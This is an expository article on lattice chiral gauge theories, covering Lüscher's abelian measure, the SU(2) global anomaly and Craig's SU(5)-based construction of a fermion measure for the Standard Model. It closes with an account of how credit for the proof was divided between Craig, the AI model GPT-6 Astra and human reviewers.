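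Other components of d^{abc} mix hypercharge with the nonabelian forces. For two SU(2) indices, one adds the hypercharges of the pairs that interact through the weak force. Three colours of quark pairs and one lepton pair give 3(1) + (−3) = 0. For two SU(3) indices, the coloured fields give 2(1) + (−4) + 2 = 0. Witten attributes the absence of anomalies to the 15 components also forming an anomaly-free representation of the larger group SU(5).

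The charges also add up to zero. This is necessary for the theory to be consistent on a general curved spacetime, but not on a flat periodic lattice. Lüscher's example of an acceptable U(1) theory has eight fermions of charge 1 and one of charge −2, so the cubes of the charges add up to zero but the charges add up to 6.

The condition d^{abc} = 0 cancels only the leading term of the lattice anomaly for smooth gauge fields. Most gauge fields in the path integral are not smooth at the scale of the lattice spacing, and the current has to compensate exactly for the anomaly that remains.

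### The form of the abelian lattice anomaly

For U(1), each link is a phase, and the field strength F_{μν}(x) is the angle of a plaquette. Lüscher admits only fields with |F| below a limit ε < π/3. The total flux out of an elementary cube is an integer multiple of 2π. Because each of the six faces contributes less than π/3 in magnitude, the total is smaller than 2π in magnitude and must be zero, so the lattice contains no magnetic monopoles. On an infinite lattice, one can then write every link as e^{iA_μ(x)}, with a potential A whose lattice curl is exactly F.

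Lüscher, in *Topology and the axial anomaly in abelian lattice gauge theories*, used this potential to determine the form of the anomaly. The anomaly of a single fermion is local and gauge-invariant, and its sum over all sites does not change when the gauge field changes in a limited region. He proved that any quantity q(x) with these properties has the form

q(x) = α + β_{μν}F_{μν}(x) + γ ε_{μνρσ}F_{μν}(x)F_{ρσ}(x+μ̂+ν̂) + ∂*_μk_μ(x),

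where α, β and γ are constants, k is a gauge-invariant local current and ∂*_μk_μ is its lattice divergence.

To prove the formula, one first shrinks the potential from A to zero and adds up the changes in q. This expresses q as a constant plus a sum of A over the lattice, weighted by a current. The current has zero divergence because q is gauge-invariant, so by a lattice version of the Poincaré lemma it is the divergence of an antisymmetric tensor. Moving the difference operator from the tensor to A turns A into F, and further steps of this kind lead to the formula.

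For the gauge anomaly, the lattice symmetries rule out the terms with α and β. The coefficient γ is proportional to Σe³, because the overlap operator differs between fermions only in that each link is raised to the power e. When this sum is zero, 𝒜 = ∂*_μk_μ holds exactly at any lattice spacing for all admissible fields, rough or smooth. The measure can then cancel the remaining anomaly.

### Filling in a strip between two paths

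The current k satisfies the divergence condition, but nothing guarantees that it gives the right phases around loops. To get those, Lüscher shrinks the gauge field along the path

U_t(x,μ) = e^{itA_μ(x)}, 0 ≤ t ≤ 1.

The field strength along the path is tF, so every field on it is admissible. Changing A slightly to A + η gives a nearby path, and the two paths enclose a narrow strip in the space of gauge fields. Integrating the projector curvature over this strip gives a number proportional to η, which is a first candidate for the measure term.

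A two-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose the gauge fields form a plane with coordinates (u,v) and the curvature is a constant B. The origin, (u,v) and (u+du, v+dv) are the corners of a thin triangle with signed area (u dv − v du)/2, so the measure term is B(u dv − v du)/2. Around a closed loop, the signed areas add up to the enclosed area, and the total phase is B times that area, as the curvature requires.

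The strip integral changes if one adds a gauge transformation to A, so Lüscher includes a correction:

𝔏_η = i∫₀¹dt Tr{P̂₋[∂_tP̂₋, δ_ηP̂₋]} + ∫₀¹dt Σ_x {η_μ(x)k_μ(x) + A_μ(x)δ_ηk_μ(x)}.

Here k is the current from the anomaly formula, averaged over the lattice symmetries, and both integrals use the fields U_t. The second integrand is the change in Σ_x A_μk_μ, so its integral acts like a redefinition of the phase φ_v and does not affect the phases around small loops. Since ∂*_μk_μ = 𝒜, the change in this integral under a gauge transformation cancels the change in the strip integral, and the divergence of the resulting current is exactly 𝒜. Potentials that give the same links differ only by a gauge transformation, so the current depends only on the links.

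### Magnetic flux on a finite lattice

On a periodic lattice with L sites in each direction, the flux through any complete plane is 2πm, where m is an integer. While the field stays admissible, m cannot change and satisfies |m| < εL²/2π. For ε = 1/30 and L = 32, |m| is at most 5. The admissible fields fall into separate sectors, one for each set of fluxes. Within a sector, every field is the product of a standard field that carries the flux, a field with zero field strength, and a factor e^{iA}, where A is a periodic potential that can be shrunk to zero. The fields with zero field strength can't all be shrunk in this way. They include phases acquired in going around the lattice, and they form a torus of high dimension.

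Fermions can also travel around the lattice, which makes the infinite-lattice current wrong by an amount of order e^{−L/ρ}, up to powers of L, where ρ is the range of the overlap operator. Lüscher removes this error with an argument about whole numbers. The integral of the curvature mismatch over any two-dimensional torus in the space of fields must be a multiple of 2π. On a large enough lattice, the integral is smaller in magnitude than 2π, so it must be zero. A small extra current can then correct the curvature. The remaining error in the divergence condition adds up to a whole number over the lattice, so it vanishes for the same reason.

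The remaining loops circle the torus. One kind turns the axes at a single site through a full circle, and the divergence condition makes the two phases agree for these loops. Another kind raises the phase around one direction of the lattice from 0 to 2π. A reflection of all four coordinates maps this loop onto itself in reverse, which fixes the phase up to a sign for each fermion of odd charge. The signs cancel if, for every odd number e, an even number of fermions have charge e or −e. Without flux, anomaly cancellation is enough to ensure agreement, since Σe³ = 0 requires an even number of odd charges in total. Lüscher did not know whether the stricter rule for sectors with flux is a real limitation or a defect of the proof. The hypercharges of one Standard Model generation satisfy the stricter rule, with six fermions of charge ±1 and two of charge ±3.

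The construction thus covers hypercharge on its own. It does not determine the relative weights and phases of the flux sectors, and Lüscher considered it mainly of theoretical interest because it was not practical for simulations.

### Why scaling fails for nonabelian fields

For SU(2) or SU(3), the components of the potential are matrices that do not commute, and the field strength has a second term:

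F = dA + A∧A.

The first term contains derivatives of A and the second its commutators. Replacing A by tA gives t dA + t² A∧A, so the two terms shrink at different rates. If F = 0 at t = 1, then A∧A = −dA, and the field strength along the path is (t − t²) dA, which reaches dA/4 at t = 1/2. Since dA can be arbitrarily large, the path can leave the admissible fields even though it starts and ends at zero field strength.

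A single plaquette shows this. SU(2) matrices represent rotations, so let the four links be rotations by 180° about the z axis, 180° about the y axis, 0°, and 180° about the x axis. With suitable signs, the plaquette is exactly the identity. Halving every angle leaves a net rotation of 90°. The SU(2) matrix for this rotation is a distance 2 sin 22.5° ≈ 0.77 from the identity, but Neuberger's bound guarantees a gap in H only for distances up to about 0.048.

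In this example, a change of axes could turn all four links into the identity before the scaling begins, but the path would then depend on the choice of axes, which the construction must avoid. This problem doesn't arise in the abelian case, because dA is the same for every choice of axes.

The classification of the anomaly doesn't carry over either. Lüscher recast the problem by letting the lattice gauge field depend on two additional continuous coordinates. In these 4+2 dimensions, a single quantity encodes both the divergence and curvature conditions. Leaving aside loops that cannot shrink, a suitable local current exists exactly when that quantity is the divergence of a gauge-invariant local current. For anomaly-free fermions, Lüscher showed that it is such a divergence to every order in the lattice spacing, but he did not show this at any fixed spacing.

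### Partial results before 2026

Perturbation theory avoids both obstacles because it needs only links close to the identity. In *Lattice regularization of chiral gauge theories to all orders of perturbation theory*, Lüscher constructs the current for every compact gauge group and every anomaly-free set of fermions. At lowest order the commutators drop out and the components of A behave like independent abelian fields, so the abelian classification applies. He then subtracts a gauge-invariant expression with the same lowest-order part and repeats the argument at the next order. Hiroshi Suzuki had already solved this problem in a more complicated way.

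The current starts at the fourth power of A, so it adds interactions among five or more gauge particles. These vanish in the continuum limit at the first order in which they appear, and a calculation of an ordinary electroweak process would probably never need them. But an expansion in powers of A does not capture global anomalies or gauge fields far from the identity. Lüscher's lectures *Chiral gauge theories revisited* therefore list a general nonperturbative construction as "still missing".

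Suzuki also found a nonperturbative measure for fermions in real representations, in which particles and their antiparticles respond to the gauge field in the same way. The curvature and the anomaly change sign when a representation is replaced by its complex conjugate. For a real representation the replacement makes no difference, so both are zero. A current of zero then satisfies the local conditions, and only the condition on loops that cannot be shrunk to a point remains. The Standard Model's representation is not real, because its hypercharges include 6 but not −6.

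Daisuke Kadoh and Yoshio Kikukawa came closer to the physical theory with a measure for the electroweak forces, SU(2) and hypercharge together. According to Craig, it applies to sufficiently large lattices, but only in the sectors without hypercharge magnetic flux. It also leaves out the gluon field.

Kikukawa later proposed a gauge-invariant measure for Spin(10), a group that contains SU(5). The 16-component representation of Spin(10) holds one generation of Standard Model fermions plus a right-handed neutrino. The proposal therefore includes all three Standard Model forces, but Craig lists as open questions whether the measure is smooth and local on general admissible fields.

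## Fixing the phase around closed loops, and which theories are covered

Craig obtains a measure current for nonabelian fields without shrinking the gauge field. From the links of an admissible field he builds the reconstructed connection, a smooth gauge field on continuous spacetime. It supplies the links of finer and finer auxiliary lattices, each with a third of the previous spacing. The current is a sum of terms, each of which compares the chiral projectors on two successive lattices. Craig proves that it is smooth and local, has the required divergence, and gives the right phase around every loop of gauge fields that can shrink to a point without leaving the admissible fields.

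The loops that cannot shrink remain. For a closed loop γ, let W[γ] be the phase from the current and 𝒯[γ] the phase from the chiral projector. The two must be equal. If the sum stops at an auxiliary lattice of spacing h, the phases of the lattices in between cancel, which leaves

W_h[γ] = 𝒯[γ] / 𝒯[γ_h],

where γ_h is the loop of fine-lattice fields that the reconstructed connection supplies. The current therefore defines a measure only if the leftover phase 𝒯[γ_h] tends to 1 for every closed loop as h goes to zero.

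A well-behaved current does not guarantee that W equals 𝒯 around every closed loop. Matching curvatures keep the ratio W/𝒯 constant as a loop is deformed, but for a loop around a hole in the space of admissible fields, that constant could be −1 instead of 1, and sharper bounds on the current would not change it.

### The SU(2) anomaly and the number of doublets

This happens for a single left-handed SU(2) doublet, a pair of fermions that the SU(2) matrices mix. Its cubic anomaly vanishes because d^{abc} is zero for every representation of SU(2), but Witten argued in 1982 that the theory is still inconsistent.

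In continuous spacetime, a gauge transformation assigns an SU(2) matrix to every point. Such assignments fall into two classes (in symbols, π₄(SU(2)) = ℤ₂), and only those in one class deform continuously to the identity. Bär, in *On Witten's global anomaly for higher SU(2) representations*, recalls what follows. Take a gauge field A and a transformation g from the other class, and follow the eigenvalues of the Dirac operator along a path from A to its transform A^g. The eigenvalues form complex-conjugate pairs, and the spectrum is the same at both ends. Along the way, however, an odd number of pairs cross zero and exchange their members. The fermion integral of one doublet is a product with one member from each pair, so it changes sign:

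Z_F(A^g) = −Z_F(A).

The two fields are physically the same, yet their contributions to the path integral cancel.

A shorter version of the argument uses an instanton field, which has one unit of topological charge. A doublet has one zero mode in such a field, so the numbers N and N̄ of allowed fermion and antifermion states differ by one. The gauge transformation that equals −1 at every site leaves every link unchanged, since the signs at the two ends cancel, but it multiplies each of the N + N̄ fermion integration variables by −1. Because N + N̄ is odd, the measure changes sign while the gauge field stays the same. Witten explains in his 2026 note that the two versions detect the same anomaly. In four dimensions, if the gauge group is connected and simply connected (every closed path in it shrinks to a point), this is the only possible anomaly besides the usual cubic and gravitational ones.

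With an even number of doublets, the signs cancel. A larger SU(2) multiplet also contributes a sign if 2 tr T₃² is odd, where T₃ is the diagonal generator. This quantity is 1 for a doublet (isospin 1/2), 10 for isospin 3/2 and 35 for isospin 5/2, so a single isospin-5/2 multiplet has this anomaly but a single isospin-3/2 multiplet does not.

One generation of the Standard Model has four doublets, three from the up and down quarks (one for each colour) and one from the electron and its neutrino. *Anomaly and Cobordism Constraints Beyond the Standard Model* (2020) also checks a finer anomaly, which depends on the number of doublets modulo four and vanishes too. Kadoh and Kikukawa used the count of four in *A construction of the Glashow-Weinberg-Salam model on the lattice* (2007). With the hypercharge links set to 1, the four doublets respond identically to the SU(2) field, so each contributes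 the same phase around a loop, either +1 or −1, and the product of the four is +1.

On a lattice, the anomaly appears in the phases around a closed loop of gauge fields. The matrices at different sites are independent, so every lattice gauge transformation can be deformed continuously into the identity, including those that resemble a g from the nontrivial class. In *Global Anomalies in chiral gauge theories on the lattice*, Bär and Campos (2000) built a closed loop from two paths. The first is a path of such transformations and has no continuum counterpart, and the second returns to the starting field. For one doublet, the projector phase around this loop is exactly −1 once the lattice spacing is small enough. The measure current is of the order of the spacing along the whole loop, so W is close to +1 and the two phases disagree.

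An SU(2) doublet is equivalent to its complex conjugate, so Craig's comparison terms all vanish, just as the curvature and the anomaly vanish for Suzuki's real representations. The current then gives W = 1, and the leftover phase on the Bär–Campos loop stays at −1 however fine the auxiliary lattice is.

SU(5) should not have this problem. *Wess-Zumino-Witten term on the lattice* places the SU(2) matrices in a corner of SU(3), where π₄ is zero, so the larger group contains a path from g to the identity that has a continuum counterpart. *On asymptotically and anomaly-free SU(N) chiral gauge theories for arbitrarily large N* (2026) notes that SU(N) gauge theories with N ≥ 5 have no anomaly of this kind. But both results concern smooth fields, and Lüscher's review *Chiral gauge theories on the lattice with exact gauge invariance* warns that a lattice theory might have unexpected global anomalies.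 Craig therefore has to control every closed loop of admissible lattice fields.

### An auxiliary connection with paired fermions

The parameter t labels the fields along one closed loop of admissible SU(5) fields. The reconstructed connection comes with a five-dimensional colour space, on which the SU(5) matrices act, at every spacetime point and every t. Because the loop closes, these colour spaces sit over a five-dimensional base, the product of four-dimensional periodic spacetime and a circle for t.

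Craig first chooses a colour vector that varies smoothly over this base and never vanishes. Such a vector exists because it has five complex components, so it is zero only where ten real numbers vanish at once, which a generic choice avoids in five dimensions. The same argument gives a second vector in the four remaining colour directions, where eight real numbers would have to vanish. He then introduces an auxiliary connection that keeps both vectors fixed and acts only on the other three colours, through SU(3) matrices.

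Under this SU(3) the five colours split into a triplet and two singlets. The 15 fermion components of one generation form two SU(5) multiplets, the **10** and the **5̄**. The ten fields of the **10** correspond to pairs of different colours. Pairs within the triplet form an antitriplet, mixed pairs form two triplets, and the last pair is a singlet. The **5̄**, whose fields transform as the complex conjugates of the five colours, adds an antitriplet and two singlets. In total,

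**10** ⊕ **5̄** → 2·**3** ⊕ 2·**3̄** ⊕ 3·**1**.

Each triplet is paired with an antitriplet, so the auxiliary connection causes no more difficulty than the gauge field does in QCD. The auxiliary SU(3) need not be the group of the strong force, and the definition of the measure does not use it.

The pairing fixes the phase exactly. Let J be the operation that takes the complex conjugate of a fermion field, exchanges triplets with their partners and multiplies the spin components by a fixed matrix. Applied twice, the colour part of J returns the original field and the spin part returns minus it, so J² = −1. Let K be the unitary matrix that carries the allowed states once around the loop, including the rotation of the colour axes by the auxiliary connection. This K commutes with J. If Kv = λv, then

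K(Jv) = J(λv) = λ̄ (Jv),

because J conjugates numbers. The vectors v and Jv are always perpendicular, since

(Jv, v) = (Jv, J²v) = −(Jv, v).

The eigenvalues of K therefore come in pairs λ, λ̄. The product of each pair is 1, so the determinant is +1. The rotation of the axes also acts on the antifermion states, which give +1 by the same argument.

The sign of J² matters most when λ = −1. If J² were +1, Jv could equal v, and a single eigenvalue −1 could make the determinant negative. A lone SU(2) doublet has J² = +1 because the colour part of J also squares to −1.

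Craig still has to get from this +1 to the leftover phase 𝒯[γ_h], which belongs to the reconstructed connection and doesn't include the rotation of the colour axes. He joins the reconstructed connection ∇⁰ to the auxiliary connection ∇¹ by the straight line ∇⁰ + r(∇¹ − ∇⁰), with r between 0 and 1. The parameters r and t then describe a cylinder, and

𝒯[γ_h] = exp(−i ∫∫ κ_h dr dt − i ∫ m_h dt).

Here κ_h is the projector curvature on the cylinder. The quantity m_h corrects for the rotation of the colour axes and has the form of a lattice gauge anomaly.

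Both integrals vanish as h goes to zero. Anomaly cancellation in **10** ⊕ **5̄** removes every contribution with fewer than five colour matrices in its trace. The curvature contains two, one for each direction on the cylinder. The other three must come from the background gauge field, and each brings a factor of h², because the plaquettes of the auxiliary lattice differ from the identity by at most a constant times h². This gives h⁶ per site, and the number of sites grows as h⁻⁴, so κ_h is at most a constant times h². m_h starts with one colour matrix, so four must come from the background field, which gives h⁸ per site and a bound proportional to h⁴. Each refinement divides h by 3, which reduces the bounds on κ_h and m_h by factors of 9 and 81.

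The constants in the bounds can depend on the loop and the lattice size without affecting the limit, because Craig keeps both fixed while h shrinks. The proof does not contract the loop, so it works even if the space of admissible fields has holes. The phase 𝒯[γ] belongs to the original lattice and does not change with h, so the limit gives W[γ] = 𝒯[γ] exactly, at finite lattice spacing.

### The measure and its free phases

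Once the equality holds for all loops, Lüscher's reconstruction applies. Craig chooses a reference field U₀ in each connected component of the space of admissible fields, and a measure at U₀. The chiral projector carries this measure along a path to any other field U in the same component, and the factor W⁻¹ makes the result independent of the path.

Gauge invariance follows from the divergence condition. One can build any lattice gauge transformation in small steps from the identity, and at each step the current cancels the anomaly of the fermion operator. This includes transformations that leave U unchanged, such as the −1 at every site that caused trouble for the SU(2) doublet. For these transformations, the steps trace a closed loop, and the total phase around it is 1. The argument doesn't require dividing by the Dirac operator, so it also holds for fields with zero modes.

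One constant phase remains free in each component, because no admissible path connects different components, so transport cannot relate their measures. The relative phases affect predictions because the full path integral sums over the components.

Physical requirements narrow the choice. One of them is cluster decomposition, which says that distant experiments must not influence each other. Suppose a field has instanton number ν₁ in one region and ν₂ in another far away. The phase for ν₁ + ν₂ must then be the product of the separate phases, which leaves

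e^{iθν}

with a single angle θ. This is the theta angle, a parameter that gauge theories have in addition to their couplings and that perturbation theory does not detect.

According to Witten, this argument works on a four-dimensional torus if the gauge group is connected and simply connected, as SU(5) is. It can fail for quotient groups such as SU(N)/ℤ_N, in which some elements of SU(N) count as the identity. On a torus, their instanton number can be a fraction, and the fractional part cannot be confined to one region. For these groups, Witten assigns phases to a few reference fields and derives the other phases from them. None of the possible Standard Model groups is simply connected, because each includes the U(1) of hypercharge, so cluster decomposition alone may not fix all their relative phases.

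### The four Standard Model groups

To get from SU(5) to the Standard Model, Craig combines the SU(3) matrix g₃, the SU(2) matrix g₂ and the hypercharge phase z on each link into one 5×5 matrix with two blocks:

φ(g₃, g₂, z) = diag(z⁻²g₃, z³g₂).

Each matrix has determinant z⁻⁶z⁶ = 1, so it belongs to SU(5). The fermion measure for a Standard Model field is the SU(5) measure evaluated on these matrices. The path integral runs only over Standard Model links, so the theory gains no gauge particles.

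The map φ sends six elements of the product group to the identity. They are the powers of

c = (e^{2πi/3}, −1, e^{πi/3}),

where the first two entries multiply identity matrices. This element also leaves every known quark, lepton and Higgs field unchanged. On the left-handed quarks, for instance, the three factors multiply to e^{2πi/3} × (−1) × e^{πi/3} = 1. The known particles therefore cannot reveal whether c is a real symmetry operation or just another name for the identity. The gauge group could be SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1) itself, or its quotient by ℤ₂, ℤ₃ or ℤ₆.

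The four groups give the same perturbation theory but differ in the magnetic fluxes and particles they allow. Hsu (2026), in *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions*, gives the condition for a particle to be compatible with the ℤ₆ quotient: t/3 + I + n/6 must be an integer. Here t is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how the particle transforms under the centre of SU(3), I is its weak isospin, and n is its hypercharge in units of 1/6. A particle without colour or weak isospin and with one sixth of the positron's charge would violate this condition and also rule out the ℤ₂ and ℤ₃ quotients.

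Craig covers all four groups, but three of them need a stricter admissibility rule. In the full product group, a plaquette equal to c is far from the identity, but φ maps it to the identity of SU(5), where it looks like zero field strength. For the quotient by ℤ_q, with q = 1, 2, 3 or 6, Craig therefore adds z^q as a sixth diagonal entry and requires the enlarged matrix to be close to the identity. With q = 1, the plaquette c has e^{πi/3} in that entry, which is a distance 1 from the identity, so the rule excludes it. Craig uses the sixth entry only to test plaquettes, and it does not correspond to another fermion.

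The loop condition carries over from SU(5) to the Standard Model because a closed loop of Standard Model fields becomes a closed loop of SU(5) fields, with the same fermion operator and therefore the same phases. The auxiliary connections in the proof may leave the Standard Model subgroup, but they never enter the path integral. The measure also exists in sectors with hypercharge magnetic flux, provided the lattice is large enough to have admissible fields there. Kadoh and Kikukawa's electroweak measure left out these sectors.

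The argument for one generation also covers three. The measures of the generations multiply and their currents add, so the total current is three times that of one generation. Adding a right-handed neutrino to each generation leaves the current unchanged, because the neutrino does not couple to the gauge fields.

### Other gauge theories and a test for them

For a general group SU(N), Craig fixes N − 2 colour vectors in the auxiliary step. He chooses the last from three remaining colours, where a zero requires six conditions in a five-dimensional space. He cannot go further, because a vector in two colours vanishes under only four conditions, and five dimensions generally contain such points. What remains is an SU(2) that acts on two colours. The construction then works if the complete set of left-handed fermions meets two conditions:

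- **Cubic condition:** the cubic gauge anomaly cancels.
- **Pairing condition:** under the SU(2) that acts on two colours, every half-integer isospin occurs an even number of times.

The convergence and locality of the current depend on the cubic condition. The pairing condition makes it possible to define J, which must square to +1 for the phase argument to work. Conjugation C squares to −1 on a single multiplet of half-integer isospin, but on two identical copies the operation (v, w) → (Cw, −Cv) squares to +1. Multiplets of integer isospin need no partner because C already squares to +1 on them.

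Craig turns these conditions into a count of charges. For N ≥ 3, consider the matrices

g₃(θ) = diag(e^{iθ}, e^{iθ}, e^{−2iθ}, 1, …, 1),

g₂(θ) = diag(e^{iθ}, e^{−iθ}, 1, …, 1).

A state that acquires the phase e^{iqθ} has charge q. The cubic condition holds if the cubes of the g₃ charges add to zero, and the pairing condition holds if every odd g₂ charge occurs an even number of times. The characters of g₃ and g₂, which are their traces in a representation, contain all the charges needed, so the test is finite for any given set of fermions.

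In SU(5), the five colours have g₃ charges 1, 1, −2, 0 and 0. The charges in the **10** are the sums of all pairs of these: 2 once, −1 twice, 1 four times, −2 twice and 0 once. Their cubes add up to 8 − 2 + 4 − 16 = −6. The **5̄** has charges −1, −1, 2, 0 and 0, whose cubes add up to +6. Under g₂ the colours have charges 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, so charge 1 occurs three times in the **10** and once in the **5̄**. That makes four in total, and by symmetry the same is true of charge −1, so both conditions hold.

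The table compares this with an SU(3) theory that contains a **10** (the symmetric three-index tensor) and 27 antifundamentals **3̄**.

| Fermions | Sum of cubed g₃ charges | States with g₂ charge 1 | States with g₂ charge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU(5): **10** | −6 | 3 | 0 |
| SU(5): **5̄** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| SU(5) total | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| SU(3): **10** | −162 | 2 | 1 |
| SU(3): 27 × **3̄** | 162 | 27 | 0 |
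| SU(3) total | 0 | 29 | 1 |

The SU(3) theory passes the cubic test but fails the pairing test because charge 3 occurs only once. Two copies of the theory pass both tests.

Among the theories that do pass are two infinite families. One has an antisymmetric two-index tensor and N − 4 antifundamentals, for N ≥ 5, and begins with **10** ⊕ **5̄**. The other has a symmetric two-index tensor and N + 4 antifundamentals, for N ≥ 3. More generally, suppose a theory has f fundamentals, a antisymmetric and s symmetric two-index tensors, with conjugates counted negatively. Its cubic anomaly cancels if

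f + (N − 4)a + (N + 4)s = 0.

These multiplets contain 1, N − 2 and N − 2 doublets respectively. Each number is odd exactly when its coefficient in the equation is odd, so the total number of doublets is even whenever the anomaly cancels.

Tensors with more indices can also qualify. In SU(7), for example, the antisymmetric three-index tensor needs two antifundamentals to cancel its anomaly, and together they contain 12 doublets. For N ≥ 3, the construction covers any set of fermions accompanied by its conjugate, as in QCD, and two copies of any set whose cubic anomaly cancels. It also covers theories with other gauge groups whenever they can be mapped into a covered SU(N) theory, as the Standard Model can. For SU(2), the result adds no new theories, because the pairing condition admits exactly the real representations that Suzuki had already treated.

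A theory that fails the pairing test may still have a measure, but Craig's proof does not cover it. In the SU(3) example, the fermions include 28 doublets and one isospin-3/2 multiplet under the SU(2) that acts on two colours. The number of doublets is even, and isospin 3/2 does not contribute to the SU(2) anomaly. SU(3) is also simply connected, and by Witten's classification it has no global anomaly. The theory is therefore anomaly-free, and Witten's version of the construction covers it because that version works for every anomaly-free representation.

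## What Craig, GPT-6 Astra and outside experts each did

Craig describes the division of labour in the preprint's acknowledgements and in his guest post for OpenAI. He came up with the strategy, which was to extend Lüscher's abelian result by refinement, meaning by comparing overlap fermions on finer and finer lattices. According to Newsroom America's summary of the post, he lacked a proof that covered every case that mattered. GPT-6 Astra "helped turn that strategy into a construction" and took the lead on the detailed proof. Craig adds in the preprint that the strategy went through several rounds of revision with Astra and outside experts.

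### From a strategy to a proof

In the post, Craig credits Astra with suggesting the right way to carry a gauge field onto finer grids and with showing that the comparisons between grids converge to a definite answer. He describes both steps in lay terms, so matching them to the mathematics of the preprint takes some interpretation. The table gives the most likely match for each.

| Part of the work | Credit in Craig's accounts |
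|---|---|
| Compare overlap fermions on successively finer lattices | Craig |
| Carry a lattice gauge field onto a finer lattice | Astra |
| Join the coarse and fine operators without closing the gap in H | Part of the Astra-led proof |
| Show that the comparisons add up to a smooth, local current | Astra |
| Fix the phases around closed loops | Part of the Astra-led proof |
| Choose the tests | Craig and colleagues |
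| Run the tests | Astra |

The original gauge field consists only of matrices on the lattice links, but a lattice with a third of the spacing needs matrices on many edges that do not lie along any original link. The preprint fills the gaps by assigning a five-dimensional colour space to every point of continuous spacetime. At most 4⁴ = 256 lattice sites are near enough to a given point to contribute, and they get smooth weights that add up to 1. Colour vectors at two of these sites can be compared by multiplying the link matrices along a path between them. The steps along the four coordinates can be taken in 24 orders, so the construction averages all 24 products and corrects the average to an SU(5) matrix. If every plaquette lies within ε of the identity, any two of the products differ by at most 54ε.

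These comparisons are still slightly inconsistent, because comparing two sites directly gives a slightly different matrix from comparing them through a third. The construction removes this inconsistency by collecting all the weighted comparisons around a point in a single Hermitian matrix K. If the comparisons were perfectly consistent, five eigenvalues of K would be 1 and the rest 0. For an admissible field, the eigenvalues move by less than 1/8, so five stay above 7/8 and the rest stay below 1/8. The eigenvectors of those five span the colour space at that point. Following these spaces from point to point gives the reconstructed connection, a smooth gauge field that depends only on nearby links. Its transport along the edges of a lattice with spacing h gives the finer links, whose plaquettes differ from the identity by at most a constant times εh².

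Witten lists several earlier ways to fill in a lattice gauge field, including one by Gerard 't Hooft, and Craig cites precedents for selecting the eigenvectors of K. Astra's contribution here was therefore probably to find a way of filling in the field that has the properties the proof needs: smoothness, strict locality, gauge covariance, and bounds that don't depend on how fine the auxiliary lattice is.

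Lüscher's method stopped at nonabelian fields because shrinking the potential of such a field can take it out of the admissible set. The next step in Craig's preprint avoids this obstacle by interpolating between operators. The construction copies each fermion state on a coarse site to the 3⁴ = 81 fine sites around it, lets the coarse operator H act on these copies, and sets H equal to γ₅ on the remaining fine states. A straight line then joins this enlarged coarse operator to the fine one, and the proof shows that no eigenvalue crosses zero along the line. The operators in between need not belong to any gauge field, so the admissibility condition does not apply to them. Craig does not say who came up with this idea or with the auxiliary SU(3) connection that fixes the phases around closed loops.

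The convergence that Astra showed depends on the gauge anomaly cancelling, as does the argument about closed loops. This cancellation makes the comparisons shrink fast enough to outweigh the growth in the number of lattice sites, which increases by a factor of 81 with each refinement. The proof also needs similar bounds on the derivatives of each term with respect to the original links, since otherwise the current could converge without being smooth or local.

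### The text, the tests and the reviewers

The preprint has about 120 pages, roughly half of them appendices of constructions and estimates. Craig wrote some sections himself and extensively rewrote a proof that Astra had composed, but he does not list which sections he wrote. He and his colleagues proposed the tests, including a formal check of the mathematics in Lean. Astra carried them out and wrote some of the supplementary documents that describe them. Because Astra both led the proof and ran the checks on it, review by people who did not help write the proof is more valuable.

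Craig calls human experts "also essential". Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir, who have worked on lattice chiral gauge theories since the 1990s, contributed time, expertise and "probing questions" throughout the project. Andreas Kronfeld, another lattice theorist, provided expertise and comments on the manuscript. Newsroom America's summary of the guest post goes a little further, stating that all three reviewed Astra's proof. Craig's acknowledgements don't specify how much of the proof each of them worked through or what their questions changed. He also thanks Xiao-Liang Qi and Eva Silverstein for conversations, and three others, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI, for encouragement.

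The acknowledgements do not include the computing cost, the time spent, any failed attempts or any transcripts, and Newsroom America's summary adds nothing on these points. These two sources do not show whether Astra found the proof in a few days with light guidance or Craig steered it through months of false starts. OpenAI has released more information in other cases. *GPT-6 Astra*, its post announcing the model's release, included proofs of two results about prime numbers and abridged versions of the model's reasoning.

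Everything known about the division of labour comes from interested parties. Craig lists OpenAI as one of his affiliations on the preprint, and the guest post appeared on OpenAI's blog. OpenAI sells the model and benefits if Astra's part looks large. A sole author usually has the opposite incentive, but Craig credits the model with most of the technical work. That makes the broad outline believable, but confirming the details would take a record of who suggested what.

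### Authorship and credit

Craig is the only author of the preprint. He credits Astra in the acknowledgements, calling the model "essential to this result", but does not name it in the abstract or introduction. Leaving Astra off the author list follows the usual practice. Since 2023 most major journals have refused to list AI systems as authors, because an author must be able to answer for the work.

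As a result, later papers credit Craig. Witten attributes both the solution and its new ideas to him in his introduction, and doesn't mention Astra there or in the acknowledgements. But according to Craig, at least one important idea, the way to carry gauge fields to finer lattices, came from Astra.

Witten used an AI system too, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He thanks it for help with "many details" and also names it at the point in the argument where it made a difference. His version of the construction fills in a lattice gauge field cell by cell, first along the links, then across squares, cubes and four-dimensional hypercubes. The filled-in field is continuous, but its derivatives jump where two hypercubes meet. Smoothing the whole field afterwards removes the jumps but slightly changes the link matrices.

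Opus 5.5 suggested a way to have both smoothness and exact links. It uses a smooth function s(t) that equals the whole number n when t is within a small distance δ of n, and climbs from n to n + 1 in between. Replacing each coordinate t by s(t) squeezes the field of every cell into its interior. Close to a face, the field no longer changes in the direction perpendicular to that face, so neighbouring cells join smoothly. Along a link, the replacement changes only the speed of travel, so the link matrix is unchanged. Witten introduces this as a "likely variant" and mentions a second suggestion from the model, which fills the cells by a kind of linear interpolation instead of solving an equation in each one. Witten's readers can therefore see which ideas came from the AI system, while Craig's readers need the guest post, which gives them this information for only two steps.

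### The gluon formula of February 2026

The division of work is clearer for an earlier paper that used OpenAI models, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026). Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues studied how gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, scatter. A scattering amplitude is a complex number that determines the probability of a particular outcome when particles collide. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on how its spin points relative to its motion. According to a standard argument, the "tree-level" amplitude, which includes only diagrams without closed loops, is zero if exactly one gluon has negative helicity.

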